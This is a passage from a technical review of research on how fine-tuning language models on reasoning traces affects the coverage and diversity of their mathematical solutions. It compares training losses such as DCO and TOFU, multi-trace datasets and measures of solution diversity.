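These arguments explain why certainty hurts coverage, but not why cross-entropy would make a model certain. In the two-problem example, the model that is certain of a wrong answer has an infinite loss, while the hedging model has a loss of about 2.3 on each problem. If training could minimise cross-entropy on problems the model had never seen, it would favour the hedging model.

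Training instead minimises the loss on the training problems, whose answers the model can memorise. The MATH result most likely arises because the resulting certainty carries over to new problems. Chen and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its top answer on test problems rose from epoch to epoch, and that only some of its most confident answers were right. Like the data account, the objective account therefore depends on memorisation.

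### Easy problems do the most harm

MATH grades its problems from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. For each level, Chen and colleagues calculated whether a small training step on training problems the model had not yet seen would raise or lower coverage on the test set at 256 attempts. Early in the first epoch, problems from every level raised coverage. Near the end of that epoch, level 2 problems no longer helped and level 1 problems lowered coverage.

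A model that already solves easy problems has little left to learn from them, and further training on them mainly makes it more certain. This matters for the correctness filter, which drops any problem the teacher never solves and so leaves a set that is easier on average than the original. But the calculation covers only single steps at two moments in one training run. Chen and colleagues did not train a model without the easy problems to see how much coverage that would preserve.

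### Direct coverage optimisation

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a loss called direct coverage optimisation (DCO). Where cross-entropy measures how likely the model is to produce the recorded answer in one attempt, DCO measures how likely it is to produce that answer at least once in N attempts:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. With N = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, −log p. For larger N, each training step is the ordinary step multiplied by the factor

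F = N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

which shrinks as p grows. Take N = 256. When the recorded answer has a probability of 0.1%, the step keeps 88% of its usual size. At 1% it keeps 21%, and at 5% almost nothing. Training therefore stops raising the probability of an answer soon after it passes 1/N, at which point 256 attempts would probably include it, and the remaining steps go to problems the model still finds hard.

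On MATH with direct answers, DCO kept the model much less confident than cross-entropy did. Coverage at a given number of attempts was highest when the training N was close to that number. Models trained for many attempts did worse than the cross-entropy model when given only a few.

For models that write out their reasoning, p has to be the chance of reaching the right final answer by any route. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling solutions. After five epochs, DCO with N = 64 had a pass@64 of 64.3%, against 60.9% for cross-entropy, but its pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% against 9.9%. DCO already had higher coverage after the first epoch (55.3% against 51.2%), when coverage under cross-entropy was still rising, so part of its benefit does not come from preventing a later decline.

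For formal proof, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to propose one proof step at a time, using a loss that limited its confidence at each step. The strength of the limit made little difference to any one model's score. Five models, one trained with plain cross-entropy and the others with different limits, each proved between 55.6% and 56.5% of theorems from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. Together they proved 62.2%, while the cross-entropy model proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts, so models trained with different losses had evidently learned to find different proofs.

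### Later tests of the loss

In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) tested the same loss on another model, Mistral-7B. They trained it on MATH with cross-entropy for two epochs, then continued with either cross-entropy or DCO, using answers only. With N = 64, DCO raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%, with standard errors of about two points.

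They also derived a version for majority voting. An answer with a probability of 35% will usually win a vote if the next most likely answer has 10%, so raising its probability to 90% gains little. Their loss therefore concentrates training on problems where the vote is close. For this test they trained on full solutions, and the best model reached 26.2% with 64 votes, compared with 23.9% for ordinary SFT. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference is weak evidence.

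Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared several losses by training three models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and testing each on three benchmarks. Their own loss, TOFU, gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and limits how concentrated its predictions become. TOFU gave higher coverage than cross-entropy in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points, but the average success rate of single attempts was lower in eight. In the most extreme case, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, coverage was 88.0% with TOFU and 81.7% with cross-entropy, while average success was 46.8% with TOFU and 60.1% with cross-entropy.

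Another loss in the comparison, GEM, was also designed to preserve diversity, but its coverage on GSM8K was lower than that of cross-entropy for all three models. So changing the loss can change coverage when the data stay the same, but a loss designed to preserve diversity does not always increase it. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the decline to two effects of fine-tuning on small datasets, rather than to the loss alone. In their account, the model neglects patterns that are rare in the new data and forgets some of what it learned before fine-tuning.

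### Four traces per question

If cross-entropy narrows models regardless of the training data, adding more solutions to each problem should not be enough to prevent the narrowing. Jia and colleagues tested this with their version of s1K that has four traces per problem, from teachers including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and the open model GPT-OSS. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it for six epochs.

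Ordinary SFT treats the four traces as four separate examples. Jia and colleagues' alternative, set supervised fine-tuning, reserves six start tokens to mark the beginning of a solution and matches them to the traces again at every training step. The program first calculates the model's average loss per token on each trace after each start token, using only the first 1,000 tokens of the trace to save time. With six start tokens and four traces, there are 24 losses and 360 ways to give each trace a different start token. The program chooses the assignment with the lowest total loss, and the model then trains on each trace with its assigned start token in front.

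Suppose that for the two correct solutions to the farmyard problem, the loss after marker A is 1.0 for the equations and 1.2 for the supposition, and the loss after marker B is 0.9 for the equations and 1.4 for the supposition. Pairing A with the equations and B with the supposition gives a total of 2.4, while the opposite pairing gives 2.1, so A is paired with the supposition. Training then lowers the two losses in that pairing, which makes a similar pairing more likely on the next problem. A slight initial difference between the markers can therefore grow into a consistent one.

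The results on the AIME were as follows, with a control in which the program paired markers and traces at random.

| Training data and method | 2024, one attempt | 2025, one attempt | 2024, vote of six | 2025, vote of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, ordinary SFT | 57.8% | 48.8% | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Four traces, ordinary SFT | 58.2% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Four traces, random pairing | 61.8% | 55.1% | 73.0% | 67.6% |
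| Four traces, best pairing | 64.1% | 58.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

With ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on three extra traces per question added almost nothing to single-attempt accuracy in 2024 and about three points in 2025. Set supervised fine-tuning added roughly six more points in each year. However, randomly pairing markers with traces produced more than half of that gain, so finding the best pairing added only two or three points. The single-attempt scores for the best pairing also come from one marker, chosen because it had been paired with the widest range of traces. Two of the other five markers led to shorter and less accurate solutions. On models with four and eight billion parameters, set supervised fine-tuning scored only one or two points higher than ordinary SFT.

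Jia and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on several traces merges the different ways of reasoning. Their main evidence is that all six markers led to solutions of similar length and accuracy after random pairing, but differed in both after the best pairing. These differences were much the same on both years of the test. But a randomly paired marker carries no information about the trace that follows it, so the model cannot learn to connect the two. It could therefore produce the same mixture of methods after every marker without having merged them.

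Their coverage measurements are more direct evidence on the question. Set supervised fine-tuning had higher pass@k than ordinary SFT at nearly every k up to 32. On the 2025 test, ordinary SFT could catch up if the researchers sampled from it more randomly and allowed more attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy then fell. Ordinary SFT made the methods harder to sample, but the model had not lost all of them.

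It is also unclear how far the markers separate methods rather than styles. In another run, Jia and colleagues used the same four sources for every question and gave the model four markers. One marker came to correspond to the DeepSeek-R1 traces, another to the Gemini traces, and the other two to traces that GPT-OSS wrote at different levels of effort. The markers therefore distinguished the traces by source, and the sources may or may not differ in their mathematics.

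Set supervised fine-tuning changes more than the loss. Once a marker reliably goes with one kind of trace, the text before the first step indicates which approach the solution will take. The marker supplies some of the information that Nguyen and colleagues consider missing at a decision point, so the method's success supports their explanation about as well as it supports the claim that the training objective causes the narrowing.

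### The theory that one solution takes over

The training solutions discussed so far came from a fixed dataset. In STaR, a model trains on its own correct attempts, so the solutions it favours in one round are more common in the next round's data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue mathematically that such training ends with a single winning solution.

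They treat a model's behaviour on one problem as a list of every possible trace with its probability, and training as a smooth movement of those probabilities over time. Let a and b be the probabilities of two correct traces and ρ the total probability of all correct traces. Under STaR, they derive

d/dt log(a/b) = (a − b)/ρ

The left side is the rate of change of the log ratio of the two traces' probabilities. If a is larger than b, the right side is positive, so the ratio increases. This widens the gap between a and b, which makes the ratio increase faster. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, the rate is 0.25. Once the wrong traces have no probability left and a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the rate is 0.8. An exact tie would last, but any accidental lead grows until one trace has nearly all the probability, even though both are correct.

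The outcome depends on the training algorithm. In the same framework, the RL algorithm GRPO leaves the relative probabilities of correct traces unchanged, except that random sampling gradually eliminates some of them. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the correct traces more equally likely. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar state that their theorem covers these three algorithms, not every objective based on correctness.

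The equation for STaR holds only under strong assumptions. It assumes that training can adjust the probability of each trace without affecting the others, but training a real model on one trace also changes its behaviour on similar traces and other problems. The theory also assumes that any term rewarding variety is negligible. It counts two traces as different if they differ by a single word, so a collapse onto one trace is a much stronger outcome than a collapse onto one method.

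The theory's most important assumption is that a trace's advantage in training is proportional to its share of the correct attempts, which makes the lead grow. If every round of training instead reproduced the retained traces in their existing proportions, a mix of five to three would stay five to three unless luck in the sampling shifted it. STaR also departs from the smooth change the theory assumes, because Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model at the start of each round. The theory describes how self-training could narrow a model, but experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice. Little of it applies to SFT on a teacher's traces, where the model's own preferences don't influence the data.

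### Whether either cause is enough

Cross-entropy does not always narrow a model. Nguyen and colleagues used it throughout their graph experiments, and coverage held up when the solutions contained no decision point. But this result does not favour the data account over the weaker claim that cross-entropy narrows models under some conditions. The models in these experiments were nearly always right, so certainty would not have harmed their coverage.

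Theory also gives reason to doubt that the loss works against variety as such. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how often a model gives a response less than 1/N of the probability it has in the source of the training data. They prove that training with cross-entropy tends to make such cases rare, and does so sooner than it brings the model close to the source overall. The model thus ends up with the coverage of its data. The proof assumes that the model can match the source exactly. In their own experiment on a graph task, coverage could still get worse during training while the overall match kept improving, because the overall match is an average and can improve even as the model becomes worse at matching the rare responses on which coverage depends.

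A model can inherit narrowness from its data, and some results are hard to explain without the data. The prose-and-code comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is one, since they used the same loss for both training sets. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides similar evidence from two lines of models descended from one base model. The line trained to reason at length lost most of its diversity during SFT, while the other kept much of it until the later DPO stage. Both went through SFT, so that stage alone cannot account for the difference in timing. Their training data differed in many respects, though, and the comparison cannot identify which of them mattered.

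Other results are hard to explain without the training objective. DCO and TOFU raised coverage on unchanged data, and in the direct-answer experiment no alternative answer was missing from the data. Board games are another test because a position can have several equally good moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that standard SFT made models more accurate but concentrated their choices early in training, often more than their accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves per position restored only some of the variety. These results suggest that adding the missing solutions to the data does not fully remove the narrowing, though the games were small and nearly all the results come from one family of models.

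The two causes are compatible if narrowing usually requires both a step that the model cannot predict from the text so far and a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes certain of the recorded continuation. Certainty does no harm when the next step is predictable. When it isn't, a loss that levels off, such as DCO, stops the model short of certainty. Training on a second solution to the same problem also discourages certainty, because the ordinary loss is then high if the model is certain of either solution. *SED-SFT* (2026) takes both conditions into account. It attributes the loss of diversity to cross-entropy, but its method encourages variety only at tokens where the solution could plausibly have continued in another way, because variety elsewhere can reduce accuracy.

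None of these experiments varies both the data and the training objective in the same setting. An experiment could do this by training four models, one with cross-entropy and one with DCO on each of the two prose-and-code datasets. If the narrowing requires both causes, DCO should raise coverage much more on the dataset with one style per problem than on the dataset with both styles. If the objective narrows models by itself, DCO should raise coverage about equally on the two datasets.

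## The case that the narrowing is overstated

In the prose-and-code experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, pass@k at large k rose before it fell. A model can lose coverage late in training and still solve more problems than it did before fine-tuning. Researchers who compare finished models with their base models often find higher coverage after SFT, and sometimes more distinct solutions. On this view, any narrowing matters less than what the model gains from a good teacher.

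The lost variety may also have been worth little. A model that answers the rabbit problem with 8, 14 and 28 on different attempts has more varied output than one that always answers 8, but only because it makes mistakes.

### What a strong teacher can add

Traces from a stronger model can show a student steps it would rarely or never produce on its own. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on traces from its R1 model. The distilled version had clearly higher pass@k at all values of k tested, which the paper attributes to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

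Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found the same with a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models. With 256 attempts per problem on the 2025 AIME, the distilled model solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) and the base model solved 17 (56.7%). Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not improve its result.

Kim and colleagues then tested which part of the teaching produced the gain. They trained the base model on traces from QwQ-32B, but only for questions that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%. With more attempts, however, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it, even though the training set had as many as four correct traces per question. They conclude that distillation increases coverage only when it adds new knowledge.

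Their training set had at most 30,000 traces, compared with about 800,000 for DeepSeek's model, so the smaller dataset might also explain the difference. Of 18 questions that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, their model never solved seven, and DeepSeek's never solved two. Some of those failures are probably luck, because a model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256. Still, the experiment suggests that new material from a teacher can hide a narrowing that shows up when the material is familiar.

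### Counting distinct solutions

Coverage shows how many problems a model can solve, but not how many ways it can solve each one. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues tried to count those ways in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025). They compared base models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions trained by RL, by SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces, or by SFT followed by RL. They sampled 256 solutions from each model for every problem in two years of the AIME and in the 2023 AMC, an easier competition.

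They separated correct solutions from incorrect ones and compared every pair within each set using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of characters two texts share. A clustering program then merged the most similar solutions into groups and kept merging until no two groups had an average similarity above 60. Each remaining group counted as one distinct solution.

SFT raised the number of distinct correct solutions and left many distinct incorrect ones. RL lowered both numbers, whether it started from the base model or from the SFT model. The pattern was the same on a set of programming problems, with other similarity thresholds, and with a score based on words instead of characters. Matsutani and colleagues think SFT followed by RL works well because SFT supplies new correct solutions and RL then removes incorrect ones.

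They also sorted the sentences in the solutions by meaning into 2,000 types. After RL, the models relied more heavily on a few types, and after SFT they spread their sentences more evenly. RL models used much the same types as the models they started from, while SFT models used a noticeably different mix. This is some evidence that SFT adds material instead of rearranging what was there. But some types reflect a style of writing, such as one made up of remarks like "Wow, this is getting messy", so a model that learns to think aloud like DeepSeek-R1 will use new types of sentence without learning any new mathematics.

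### The test with one trace per problem

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on several responses per problem, so the main comparison is weak evidence about datasets that have only one. Matsutani and colleagues covered that case in an appendix. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for five epochs on s1K-1.1, the dataset used to train s1.1, which has one trace per question, and repeated the analysis. The trained model again produced more distinct correct solutions than the base model, and its sentences were again spread more evenly over the types.

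This result counts against the simplest form of the worry about survivorship bias. If training on one surviving solution per problem always left a model with fewer ways to succeed, the number should have fallen.

The result does not show that one trace is as good as several. Matsutani and colleagues did not train a comparison model on several traces for the same questions, so more traces might have raised the count further. Testing this would require comparisons at a fixed training budget. The paper also reports the count only at the end of training, so it could have peaked earlier and then fallen. The result also depends on the count, which may treat a reworded solution as a new one and tends to rise with the number of correct solutions.

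### Wording, meaning and method

Two solutions to the rabbit problem can differ only in wording, for example if one calls the unknowns c and r and the other x and y. They differ in meaning if they make different statements, for example if one concludes there are 8 rabbits and the other 14. They differ in method if one sets up equations and the other starts by supposing that all the animals are chickens. Survivorship bias in reasoning data is mainly a concern about method, which is the hardest of the three to measure automatically.

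Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, checked how well common measures detect a change of method. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Two human annotators applied this definition to each of 80 pairs of solutions to MATH problems, and they agreed on 80% of them.

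Lee and colleagues then scored each pair's similarity using shared word sequences and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On both measures, some pairs with the same approach scored as very different, and some pairs with different approaches scored as very similar. Light rewriting, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. Solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text regardless of method, because they restate the question and present the answer in the same format.

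They did not test chrF, but it probably has the same weakness because it scores shared characters. Matsutani and colleagues print the openings of two incorrect attempts by a distilled model at one geometry problem. The two have a chrF similarity of about 30, far below the threshold of 60. Yet both note that two tangents have equal length, turn to the power of a point theorem, and consider coordinates as a fallback. The attempts may diverge later, but their openings differ mainly in wording.

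SFT also made the solutions much longer, so they can differ in more places. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often branches into alternative ideas without following them through, and that models trained on its traces do the same. Two such traces could abandon different ideas and still solve the problem by the same method.

### More correct solutions, more clusters

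The count's other weakness appears when a base model rarely succeeds. If only four of the model's 256 attempts are correct, the count of distinct correct solutions cannot exceed four.

Suppose a model uses equations in 90% of its correct solutions and the supposition method in 10%, and that fine-tuning raises its accuracy without changing these proportions. Four correct solutions would contain about 1.3 distinct methods on average, and 100 would contain practically 2. The count rises by about half even though the model has learned no new method.

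Some exceptions in Matsutani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the AMC, where the base model already solved most problems given enough attempts, one model trained with SFT and then RL had fewer distinct correct solutions than its base. RL usually lowered this number but raised it for Llama-3.1-8B, as it might if that model had few correct solutions to begin with. Unequal length limits may have added to the effect, since the distilled models could write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt and the two smaller base models only 4,096.

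The same bias makes the finding about RL more convincing. RL produces more correct solutions, which should raise the count, but the count usually fell.

Lee and colleagues avoid the bias by counting the approaches in 16 correct solutions from each model. They used a language model to group the solutions by approach, and it agreed with human labels on 85% of the pairs. RL lowered the average number of approaches from 2.30 to 1.79 in a model with three billion parameters, and from 1.96 to 1.76 in one with seven billion. Lee and colleagues did not count approaches in models fine-tuned on a teacher's traces, so the rise that Matsutani and colleagues found after SFT has not been checked in this way.

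*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts the valid strategies in four models' solutions and in a reference set of human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. All four models answered mostly correctly but produced fewer distinct strategies than the human set contained, especially in geometry and number theory. Repeated sampling brought diminishing gains and did not close the gap. A model can therefore be accurate while using a limited range of methods, but the paper does not compare the models with their base models, so it is unclear whether training reduced that range.

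### A 62% loss of semantic diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, reports nearly the opposite result to Matsutani and colleagues. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by averaging the distance between the embeddings of each pair.

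SFT on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average. SFT on data from a broader range of sources left a second line of models with 38% less diversity than the base model. Six models trained by RL alone lost 7% on average.

The broader SFT started from the reasoning model after that model's own SFT, so the gap between 62% and 38% is not a clean comparison of narrow and broad data. The broader SFT restored some of the lost diversity rather than simply losing less. Its advantage also disappeared after the later stages of training, when the reasoning line kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the broader line kept 34%.

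On some tasks, the answers became more varied in wording as they became more alike in meaning. For stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In mathematics, variety of wording rose slightly on geometry problems, from 0.40 to 0.45, but fell on GSM8K, from 0.45 to 0.32. Measuring variety by wording alone could therefore show an increase on some tasks where the model's answers had converged in meaning.

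This study has its own weakness as a measure of reasoning, because Karouzos and colleagues deleted everything the reasoning models wrote before their final answers. One trace might use equations and another might use the supposition, yet both could end in the same short explanation of why there are 8 rabbits. The base model does not separate its reasoning from its answer, so its working was not deleted. Part of the 62% may therefore come from comparing rough working with polished summaries, although diversity also stayed low when the researchers switched the reasoning off.

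The study also does not test the effect of one solution per problem. Two teachers can write any number of solutions to the same question, and the Olmo 3 training data include material from OpenThoughts3, which has 16 QwQ-32B traces per mathematics problem. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares 16 QwQ-32B traces per question with a dataset built from several problem-solving approaches. The QwQ traces scored 10.95 and the other dataset scored 13.81 on the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a collection.

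### How much of the loss was error

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the lost variety was mistakes. They calculated the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between the correct answers alone. If training had only removed errors, the second figure would have stayed the same.

On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell by 0.121 from the base model to the final reasoning model, and the distance between correct answers fell by 0.085, so about 70% of the drop remains when incorrect answers are excluded. The following figures come from the averages for five of the six tasks compared in this way.

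| Task | All answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |

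The paper's text gives lower shares than these averages imply: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and 83% for IFEval. It gives a share below 10% for the sixth task, a programming test called HumanEval, so nearly all the lost variety there came from programs that did not work. On either set of figures, the loss of wrong answers explains a substantial part of the lost variety in mathematics, but less than half.

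The average distance does not rise just because a model has more correct answers, so it avoids the main bias in the cluster count. But it covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and the trained model has that many on more of the hard problems than the base model does. If harder problems produce more varied answers, the true narrowing is larger than the table shows.

Even real narrowing may do little harm. On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4%. Voting barely helped the final reasoning model, whose answers were already much alike, but that model still scored 93.4%. The share of geometry problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 50.3% to 59.7%, and the share of algebra problems rose from 75.6% to 78.8%, though the training data contains some text from the MATH problems. One clear exception was TruthfulQA, a test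 built around common misconceptions, where the share fell from 28.5% to 19.3%.

A comparison between the two fine-tuned lines gives less support to the view that the narrowing is overstated. Directly after SFT, the broader model solved 56.2% of the algebra problems on a single attempt, compared with 76.4% for the reasoning model. With 16 attempts, it solved 83.2%, compared with 78.8% for the reasoning model. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this to diversity alone, but a model can evidently beat its base and still have lower coverage than a different kind of fine-tuning would have given it.

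### What the two studies leave unresolved

Matsutani and colleagues found that SFT expands the range of correct solutions and RL shrinks it, while Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss after SFT and almost none after RL. The RL results probably differ because RL had little effect on the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, and so had little opportunity to narrow their answers. The Olmo models trained by RL alone scored between 49.8% and 61.0% on GSM8K, compared with 56.0% for the base model. By contrast, Kim and colleagues measured a rise from about 61% to 74% on MATH problems for one of the RL models that Matsutani and colleagues used.

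For SFT, part of the disagreement may arise because some measures count distinct methods while others average the difference between pairs of solutions. Suppose a base model solves a problem eight times by one method and eight times by another. Of the 120 possible pairs of solutions, 64 combine different methods. After fine-tuning, the model uses one method 14 times and two others once each. The number of methods has risen from two to three, but only 29 pairs now combine different methods, so the average difference has fallen by more than half. The rare methods still help someone who can sample hundreds of attempts and check them all, but they do little for a vote among 16.

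The starting models differed too. Matsutani and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, several already specialised in mathematics, while Olmo 3 is a general model. The teacher is a less likely explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 supplied traces in both cases. Neither study varied the starting model and the teacher separately.

These differences do not fully reconcile the results. After SFT, correct reasoning traces became more varied as text, while correct final answers in mathematics became more alike in meaning. The models may be using a wider range of methods to reach similar explanations, or describing much the same methods in longer, more varied prose. Given Lee and colleagues' findings, rewording probably accounts for some of the apparent expansion, but how much is unknown until someone counts the methods in equal numbers of correct traces from before and after SFT.

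## Does training on several solutions per problem help?

If recording only one solution per problem causes the narrowing, recording several should prevent it. If the training objective causes it, extra solutions should help less. If researchers have overstated the narrowing, there may be little to prevent. Many teams have trained models on several solutions per problem, but most also changed something else or measured only accuracy, which can hold steady while coverage falls.

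Suppose a dataset has 1,000 problems with one solution each. Its builders could collect three more solutions to every problem and train on 4,000 examples, but any improvement might come from having four times as much data. They could instead keep the total at 1,000 by using 250 problems with four solutions each, which would show whether extra solutions are worth more than the problems they replace. Even then, all four solutions might use the same method. To test whether missing methods matter, the builders would have to keep the total fixed and also pick solutions that use different methods.

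### More solutions and more data

Training on extra solutions raised accuracy well before the current reasoning models appeared. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used fine-tuned models to sample many solutions to the GSM8K training problems and kept the correct ones whose calculations differed. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on solutions pooled from several models scored 49.3% on GSM8K, up from 35.9% after ordinary SFT. The gain grew with the number of distinct solutions, but adding distinct solutions also enlarged the training set.

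Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, found a similar gain on problems that combine text and images. They sampled one, two, four or eight traces per question from a teacher model, kept those with verified answers, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each set. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 50.5 with one sample to 52.7 with two, 52.9 with four and 55.2 with eight. They attribute the gain to the diversity of the answers, but did not measure that diversity.

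Their dataset also grew from about 59,000 traces to 583,000. With at most eight traces per question, the larger set must cover at least about 73,000 questions, so the extra sampling probably added questions that the teacher had failed on its first attempt. Filtering the larger set by length lowered the average to 54.2, and filtering it by difficulty lowered the average to 51.3. Zhang and colleagues also attribute these drops to lost diversity, but filtering leaves less data as well.

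A team with money for a larger dataset must decide whether to spend it on new problems or on new solutions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The first four have one solution per problem. The largest has 383,000 mathematics and coding problems, with nearly six solutions each on average. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on each dataset until its accuracy stopped rising, then fitted the average accuracy z on four tests to the formula

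z = a log₂ x + b log₂ y + c

where x is the number of problems and y the number of solutions per problem. They first rescaled the two logarithms to have the same spread. The fit gave a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, from which they conclude that new problems may help more than new solutions.

The estimate is rough because it fits three numbers to seven datasets, and y is the same in four of them. Because of the rescaling, a and b compare the effects of typical differences in x and y among these datasets, not the effects of doubling x or y.

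Two of their datasets can be compared more directly because they have similar numbers of problems, but one has nearly twice as many solutions per problem. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 41.3% after training on the smaller dataset and 49.3% after training on the larger one. Both models had stopped improving by the fifth or sixth epoch, so the extra solutions evidently helped in a way that more passes over the smaller dataset probably would not have.

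### Fewer problems with more solutions each

Those results suggest that replacing problems with extra solutions should cost some accuracy. Two experiments with a fixed total found almost no cost.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, trained a 32-billion-parameter base model separately on three datasets of 50 correct traces. The datasets had five solutions to each of 10 problems, two to each of 25, and one to each of 50. Single-attempt accuracy on 256 competition problems was 21.2% after training on five solutions per problem, 20.9% after two and 19.3% after one. A majority vote among 64 attempts solved 85 problems after training on five solutions per problem, and 86 after training on either two or one.

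Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small teacher make 64,000 attempts in total, spread over anywhere from 500 to 16,000 problems, and kept the correct ones. They then trained four models on each set for three epochs. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 500 problems, 128 attempts each | 4,000 problems, 16 attempts each | 16,000 problems, 4 attempts each |
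|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.0% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 28.8% |

Yu and colleagues found that a dataset with 500 problems did as well as one with 16,000. One possible reason this differs from Liu and colleagues' result is that Yu and colleagues drew all their problems from one collection, so the larger sets may have added few new topics. Liu and colleagues combined several collections in mathematics and several in coding.

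Even the set with 16,000 problems usually had more than one solution per problem. In a separate sample from the same collection, the teacher was right on 46% of its attempts, so four attempts would leave about two correct solutions on average. The experiment therefore compares a few solutions per problem with dozens and does not test a single solution.

More importantly, neither experiment measured coverage. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each test problem, which is enough to calculate pass@16, but they report it for another experiment and not for this one. Du and colleagues used a majority vote, which doesn't measure coverage because a correct answer that appears in three of 64 attempts counts towards coverage but will rarely win the vote.

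These experiments therefore cannot show whether several solutions prevent coverage shrinkage. But they suggest that a dataset builder who wants several solutions per problem can drop many problems without losing accuracy.

### Picking solutions that look different

Du and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used whatever solutions their teachers produced. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Law*, deliberately picked dissimilar ones. They collected traces from the teacher QwQ-32B for the questions in s1K and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

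| Training data | Examples | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly, one solution each | 830 | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Hard questions only, one solution each | 237 | 79.4% | 72.3% |
| Hard questions only, several dissimilar solutions each | 965 | 81.9% | 77.3% |

A model trained on about four solutions to each of 237 hard questions scored slightly higher than one trained on a single solution to each of 830 questions, with a similar number of examples. A parallel experiment on coding problems gave the same ordering. However, a gain of two points on a 30-problem test is less than one extra problem, and the two datasets differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on randomly picked solutions to the hard questions, so the gain may have nothing to do with how dissimilar the solutions were. They also report only single-attempt accuracy.

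Their measure of dissimilarity is a weak indicator of whether solutions use different methods. They used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. This distance is always at least the difference in length between the two texts, so choosing the most distant traces tends to produce a mixture of long and short ones, even if they all solve the problem in the same way.

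### A distance based on steps

Ju and colleagues built a measure meant to ignore wording and length. A language model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, describing what the solver does and leaving out the specific numbers. A second model turns each step into an embedding. The distance between two steps is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the steps' meanings diverge.

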